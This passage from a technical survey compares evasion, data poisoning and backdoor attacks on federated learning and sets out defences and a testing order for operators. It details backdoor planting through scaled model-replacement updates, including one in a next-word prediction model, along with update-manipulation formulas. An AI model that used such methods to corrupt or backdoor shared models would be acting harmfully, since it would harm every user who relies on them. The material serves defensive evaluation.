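| Outsider with queries | None | A score-based attack and a label-only attack |

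An outside attacker whose surrogate model has no defence is worth adding to the tests for comparison with published results. The difference in success between this attacker and an outsider who trains the surrogate with the defence shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

For each type of attacker, an input counts as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. Suppose PGD fools 500 of 1,000 images and a query attack fools 480, with 400 images in both groups. The attacker can choose the method that works for each image, so 580 images fail and adversarial accuracy is 42%, compared with 50% under PGD alone and 52% under the query attack alone. Results for insiders and outsiders should stay separate, because a combined figure would depend on how many of each the tester included.

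The tester then repeats the white-box attack with larger and larger budgets, which should eventually bring accuracy down to zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, either the attack is faulty or the defence is hiding its gradients. The tester also measures accuracy under random noise of the same size as each budget. The final report gives each adversarial accuracy next to the ordinary accuracy on the same inputs, along with the attack's settings and what each attacker knew.

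To choose between defences, the operator can test them all on the same clients and inputs, with plain federated adversarial training as the baseline. If a gain is small, the operator needs to repeat the training runs, because a different random seed could produce a one-point improvement like some of those from the singular-value mask. After a routine update, repeating the white-box attack on a few hundred inputs is usually enough to reveal a large loss of robustness, but the operator needs to run the full set of attackers again after a new defence or a change in how clients personalise their models.

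## Comparison with poisoning and backdoor attacks

An operator who tests a finished model also has to decide how much effort to put into defending against attackers who interfere with its training. Those attackers need different access from attackers who alter inputs after training, and a defence that stops one attack often does nothing against another.

### Corrupting the data or the update

The simplest form of poisoning is label flipping, in which a malicious client gives its training examples wrong labels and then trains as usual. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a fixed rule for an even number of classes $C$ that changes label $y$ to $C - 1 - y$. With ten digits, every 3 becomes a 6. In a second version, the client trains a surrogate model and gives each example the label with the lowest probability under that model.

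Adding more flipped data makes the client's update longer and raises the loss further. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore found that limiting how much data each client may use was an effective defence against label flipping.

A client that can modify the training software can skip the data and write any numbers it likes into its update. Reversed or random updates do a lot of damage but are easy to spot. In their survey of the federated life cycle, Li, Guo and colleagues describe a subtler attack called Little Is Enough. The attacker calculates the average $\bar\nabla$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of honest updates from the clients it controls, then shifts every parameter by a small multiple $z$ of the standard deviation:

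$$\nabla' = \bar\nabla + z\sigma$$

If honest clients change a parameter by 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $z$ is 1, the attacker sends 0.15. Many honest clients send similar values, but the attacker shifts every parameter at once, and the small shifts add up, as tiny changes to 3,072 colour values do in an adversarial example.

The strongest attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues is even closer to PGD. The malicious client takes gradient steps that raise the loss, but it changes the model's parameters rather than an input. It then scales the update back to the length of a typical honest update.

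### Planting a backdoor

Averaging makes it hard for a single malicious client to plant a backdoor. Suppose the server averages 100 equally weighted models, and the backdoor needs a parameter to move from 0.50 to 0.70. If the malicious client sends 0.70 and the others stay at about 0.50, the average is 0.502, and later rounds soon erase the difference.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, solved this problem for the attacker by scaling up the update. If $G$ is the current global model and $X$ the model with the backdoor, the malicious client sends

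$$G + \gamma\,(X - G)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which averaging will shrink the change, here 100. The client sends 0.50 + 100 × 0.20 = 20.5, and the average of 99 values of 0.50 and one of 20.5 is 0.70. The server has replaced its own model with the attacker's. This works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out. An attacker who doesn't know $\gamma$ can increase it from round to round and check whether the backdoor has appeared.

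To build $X$, the attacker trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so that the model stays accurate on other inputs. In the image experiments, the attacker wanted the model to label as birds any cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor. The trigger is already part of the scene, so nobody has to edit the image, as the attacker must when the trigger is a pattern of pixels.

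The CIFAR-10 federation had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. A single scaled update raised backdoor accuracy, the share of triggering inputs that get the attacker's label, to almost 100% without lowering ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. Over many rounds, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%. Each image backdoor was tested on only three photographs, rotated and cropped to make 1,000 versions.

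In a second experiment, about 80,000 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, and the attacker tried to make it complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. Eight malicious clients (0.01%) were enough for a backdoor accuracy of 50%. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning would need 400 clients for the same effect, but the results section gives 2.5%, which would be 2,000. By either figure, data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many malicious clients as scaling.

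Backdoors fade as honest clients continue training. Backdoors planted early disappeared quickly, but those planted when the model had nearly converged lasted much longer. Even a poorly chosen backdoor, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", worked more than 20 rounds later.

### The luck a poisoner needs

A poisoner can act only when the server picks one of its clients. Suppose that one client in 1,000 is malicious in a large federation and the server samples 100 per round. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is

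$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

The attacker therefore participates in about one round out of ten. An unscaled update counts for one hundredth of the average, and honest clients have several rounds to undo it before the attacker participates again. An attacker who scales the update needs to participate only once, and the chance of participating at least once in 50 rounds is over 99%.

The server can prevent replacement by norm-bounding, which scales any update longer than a limit $\tau$ down to that length, just as the projection in an $\ell_2$ attack shortens a perturbation. If $\tau$ is 1, one malicious client among 100 can move the average by at most 0.01 per turn. A backdoor that requires a total shift of 0.5 would take 50 turns, or about 500 rounds, and honest updates would counteract the shift throughout.

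An evasion attacker doesn't depend on sampling in this way. One client's copy of the final model is enough, and the attacker can extract the model from many phone apps without joining the federation. However, a spammer who wants to send 10,000 different messages has to alter all 10,000 and check that each still makes sense.

With a semantic backdoor, the attacker does not have to work on each input, and the backdoor also acts on inputs that other people create. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Using adversarial examples, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor would make every car that uses the model misread the advertisement without any change to the billboards.

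### The attacks side by side

| | Untargeted poisoning | Backdoor | Inference-time attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Data or updates of some clients | Data or updates of at least one client | A copy of the model, suitable data or queries, and control of the input |
| Moment of action | Training, usually many rounds | Training, sometimes one round; also at prediction time if the trigger is a pixel pattern | After training |
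| Traces | Unusual updates and lower accuracy | Unusual updates, with little change in ordinary accuracy | Altered inputs, if someone keeps them |
| Work per input | None | None for a natural trigger; one fixed edit for a pixel pattern | Usually a new alteration each time |
| After retraining from scratch without the attacker | The damage is gone | The backdoor is gone | Old inputs may still work |
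| Victims | All users | Users whose inputs contain the trigger | Users who receive the altered inputs |
| Main defences | Norm-bounding, filtering, limits on data per client | Norm-bounding, filtering, noise added to the average | Adversarial training, smoothing, query limits |

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor if the attacker does not take part, because the backdoor exists only in the corrupted model and models derived from it. Adversarial examples often still work on the retrained model, because separately trained models tend to share weaknesses.

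### Why filters miss an honest client

Many defences against poisoning look for suspicious updates. Given $n$ updates, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, Krum adds up each update's distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total.

Suppose five clients change a single parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9, and $f$ is 1. Krum adds up each client's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 15.7, so Krum rejects the last client. An evasion attacker that trained honestly and sent 1.0 has one of the two lowest totals, and the server may even choose the attacker's update as the next global model.

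Nothing in an honest update shows what the client will do after training, so a better filter wouldn't help. Li and colleagues make this point about the clients in their attack. Rejecting the update would come too late to protect the parameters, because the server sends the model before it receives the update. Rejection could still reduce the influence of the attacker's data on the target, which might make a surrogate trained on that data somewhat less useful.

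More elaborate filters have the same limit. *FedSurrogate* (2026) compares clients on the layers where a backdoor is most likely to show. It replaces those layers in a suspicious client's model with the layers of the most similar trusted client, which can neutralise a backdoor while keeping the rest of the client's model. If the client trains honestly, there is no backdoor to remove, and the client still has the model it received.

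Nguyen and colleagues warn that people sometimes misclassify evasion as data poisoning. But their list of defences against evasion includes a method that screens out clients whose models give unusual outputs. This screening could catch a client that trains on altered inputs, but not one that trains honestly and attacks later.

Filters can fail against backdoors too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier. Honest updates were noisy and far apart, so Krum was likely to select a backdoored model that the attacker kept close to the current one. Krum then used that model without averaging, so the attacker didn't need to scale the update. Filters also have to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

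Norm-bounding reduces accuracy much less. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared ways of combining updates from 1,000 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data and no attacker. Plain averaging and norm-bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%, but basic Krum reached only 46.9%.

### Which threat is more realistic

Xiong and colleagues argue that evasion is more practical than poisoning, because studies of poisoning assume that the attacker controls 10% to 25% of the clients. They rely mainly on Shejwalkar and colleagues, who point out that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for poisoning data and 0.01% for manipulating updates, which requires breaking into the training software.

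An attacker would need 100,000 phones to control even 0.01% of Gboard's installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate $25 per phone, so the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app, and such a team could probably make more money by stealing passwords.

The next table gives the accuracies that Shejwalkar and colleagues report in their introduction for plain averaging, with no defence.

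| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that most poisoning fails at realistic scale even without a defence. The table supports that for poisoned data, but one client in 10,000 that manipulated its updates lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the datasets. The paper reports these losses inconsistently. Its results section gives the FEMNIST loss as about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for manipulated updates.

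The accuracy measure also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. Shejwalkar and colleagues report the model's best accuracy in any round. Without a limit on updates, their attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, and the model learns nothing more after the server first picks a malicious client. With 50 clients per round and a malicious share of 0.01%, that first pick takes about 200 rounds on average. The last column therefore mostly shows how good the model was before the attack. An operator who notices the damage can return to the earlier version, but would have to stop training or find the attacker.

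The case against poisoning is much stronger when the server uses norm-bounding, which limits the length of updates. With this defence, poisoning reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. For a keyboard app that uses norm-bounding, the evidence supports Xiong and colleagues' view of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not study backdoors. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the eight malicious clients were 0.01% of the federation, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, but the server did not limit the size of updates. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added clipping (their term for norm-bounding) and random noise, the attack still worked for some sentences if at least 5% of a round's 1,000 clients were malicious. An attacker would need to control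 about 5% of the whole federation, or 50 million Gboard phones, to have that many in a typical round. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the backdoors but also made the model much worse at its normal task.

Later backdoor attacks take norm-bounding into account. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), for example, treats norm-bounding as a necessary part of the system and improves the attack by anticipating the other clients' updates. The 5% figure may therefore no longer hold.

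Attackers may not need real phones either. According to *XFED* (2026), two recent attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, use fake clients that run in emulators or virtual machines at relatively low cost. Whether these attacks succeed depends on whether the server checks that clients are genuine. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it does, and say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues point to example code in which two fake clients ruin a model, which shows that the attack takes little skill when the server doesn't check.

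*XFED* presents a poisoning attack in which malicious clients don't have to coordinate, whereas the usual attacks require them to agree on an update. This removes a practical obstacle, but according to the paper, successful poisoning typically requires about 20% of clients. Unless the new attack works with a far smaller share, recruiting enough phones remains the main difficulty in a large federation.

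In a small federation, the number of participants protects the model much less from poisoning. One bank out of ten takes part in every round and has about a tenth of the weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider manipulated updates unlikely there, because the members have contracts, professionally maintained software and a lot to lose. This argument about motive is weaker for evasion, because a dishonest bank could follow the contract throughout training and later use its copy of the model in an attack that the other members would have trouble proving.

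Xiong and colleagues give less weight to evasion's need for control of the victim's input. They criticise poisoning studies for unrealistic settings, but their own experiments simulated only 10 or 100 clients. Scale matters less for evasion, since under FedAvg one copy of the model is as useful in a federation of a hundred members as in one of a million. With personalised models, though, a larger federation may contain more varied victims.

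The attackers may also have different goals. A company that wants to make a competitor's service slightly worse for everybody would gain little from evasion and more from poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator may never notice that a model is stuck at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%. Evasion is a more realistic threat than poisoning when the attacker supplies the input and can get a useful copy of the model, as with a spam filter, but a less realistic one for next-word prediction.

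### Attacks that combine training and prediction

A universal perturbation resembles a backdoor trigger because the attacker adds the same change to every input. But a trigger works because someone trained the model to respond to it, while a universal perturbation exploits something the model learned from honest data. To tell the two apart, a tester who finds a pattern that fools the model on many images can retrain without the suspected clients. If the pattern stops working, it was probably a trigger. If it still works, the weakness more likely comes from the task or the data.

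Pixel-pattern backdoors require the attacker to act during both training and prediction, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues call them strictly weaker than adversarial examples. A backdoor can still be more useful to the attacker. Once it is in the model, the attacker needs no gradients or queries, and the trigger may keep working on a model that resists ordinary adversarial examples.

A client can also use training to make later evasion easier. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), Zizzo and colleagues study an attacker who submits a model that appears robust only because its inflated scores hide the gradient. The server tries to catch such models by calculating robustness certificates on its own images.

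An attacker who knows about this check can train the malicious model to pass it. Zizzo and colleagues found that checking certified accuracy alone worked against this attacker only when the later perturbations were small. When the perturbation budget was large compared with the certified distance, the model passed the check but still failed under attack. But the more images the model had to certify, the more robust it became on other images as well. The server can therefore limit the damage by requiring certificates at a distance close to the perturbation budget it needs to defend against.

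Poisoned data can do similar harm outside federated learning. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) presents training data that reduce a model's certified radius even when its owner uses a robust training method. The certificate is still correct for that model, but training on clean data might have given a much larger radius.

### Adversarial examples as poison

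Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023), in *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, turned evasion into a training-time attack. Their federation consisted of ten devices that learned to recognise ten types of radio modulation, the ways in which a signal can carry data. All ten trained honestly for the first 25 rounds. From then on, three of them did the following in each round:

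1. They received the global model and computed the gradient of its loss for each of their training signals.
2. They added a perturbation in the direction of that gradient, scaled to a fixed power.
3. They trained on the altered signals with the correct labels and sent the server the result without scaling it.

The attack made the global model worse at recognising ordinary signals. Wang and colleagues report that a single malicious device with a weak perturbation could do harm, and that the damage grew with the number of devices. They call the attack model poisoning, although the devices change their data rather than their updates.

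The follow-up, *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (2023), compared several ways of producing the poison. With strong perturbations and IID data, PGD caused a 34% greater loss of accuracy than label flipping, 25% more than random noise and 8% more than one-step examples. The paper also proposes a defence that almost completely removed the damage with IID data and greatly reduced it with non-IID data.

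The strongest perturbations had about 65% of the signal's power, although Wang and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible. They were 8.1 decibels above the background noise, compared with 10 decibels for the signal. A server that could inspect the data might detect a change that large, but it normally has no access to the data.

This poison consists of adversarial examples with correct labels, as does the data used in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues chose it because adversarial training with very large perturbations makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. The attack differs from the defence mainly in its perturbation budget. An honest client that accidentally enters a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.03 could do similar harm, so an operator who uses federated adversarial training should set the budget centrally and check accuracy on ordinary inputs after each round.

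### When defences help or hinder one another

Adversarial training may also protect against some poisoning. Kim and colleagues let 10 of 40 clients scramble their training labels. Accuracy fell for FedAvg and FedEM, but the versions with adversarial training, including pFedDef, withstood the attack better. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because these models had already trained on abnormal data. The evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only label flipping by a quarter of all clients, which is a very large share, and the results appear only as a graph for one dataset.

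There is no strong reason to expect adversarial training to remove backdoors. A trigger that turns a few pixels from black to white is far outside the usual perturbation budget, and a semantic backdoor doesn't change the image at all. Adversarial training might even help the attacker if a conspicuous trigger becomes one of the few features that reliably predict a label. A tester can measure the effect by planting the same backdoor in two federations, one with adversarial training and one without, and comparing backdoor accuracy after the same number of rounds.

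Filtering client updates can undermine adversarial training when only some clients have the computing power for it. Their updates differ from those of ordinary clients, so a filter that favours the largest cluster may discard them. If 20 of 100 clients do adversarial training, basic Krum could select an ordinary client's update round after round, and the final model would have almost none of the robustness that those 20 clients trained for. Norm-bounding is less risky, as long as the limit is high enough to allow the larger updates that adversarial training may produce.

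Personalisation causes a different conflict, because it makes the clients' models differ, which can weaken evasion by insiders, but Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can't repair a badly corrupted global model. Kim and colleagues add that FedEM and pFedDef may not be compatible with the usual robust ways of combining updates, because the server averages several networks instead of one. Without such protection, a client could ruin the shared networks by sending very large numbers. Limiting the length of the update to each network separately would be an obvious first fix to test.

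### Choosing which threat to test first

The order of testing depends on who supplies the input, how easily an attacker can add clients and what the server does with their updates.

| Situation | Test first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies the input and can read the model | White-box PGD | One copy is enough, and filters don't detect the attacker |
| The victim supplies the input, as with a keyboard | A semantic backdoor | The attacker can't alter what the victim enters |
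| The server averages updates of any length | One scaled update | A single client can replace the model in one round |
| Anyone can register clients without a device check | Poisoning by many fake clients | The attacker can cheaply increase its share |
| A few organisations take part in every round | White-box PGD, then a scaled update from one member | Each member has both a copy of the model and a large weight |
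| Clients do adversarial training | PGD on the finished model, with its scores scaled down | A malicious client may have made the model look robust |

If several rows apply, the operator can add norm-bounding immediately, since it takes little computation and had no measurable effect on accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The evasion tests usually come next because they need only the finished model. A poisoning test needs a new training run for each share of malicious clients it tests. If one run takes two days, testing five shares takes ten days, while PGD on 1,000 images may take a few minutes.
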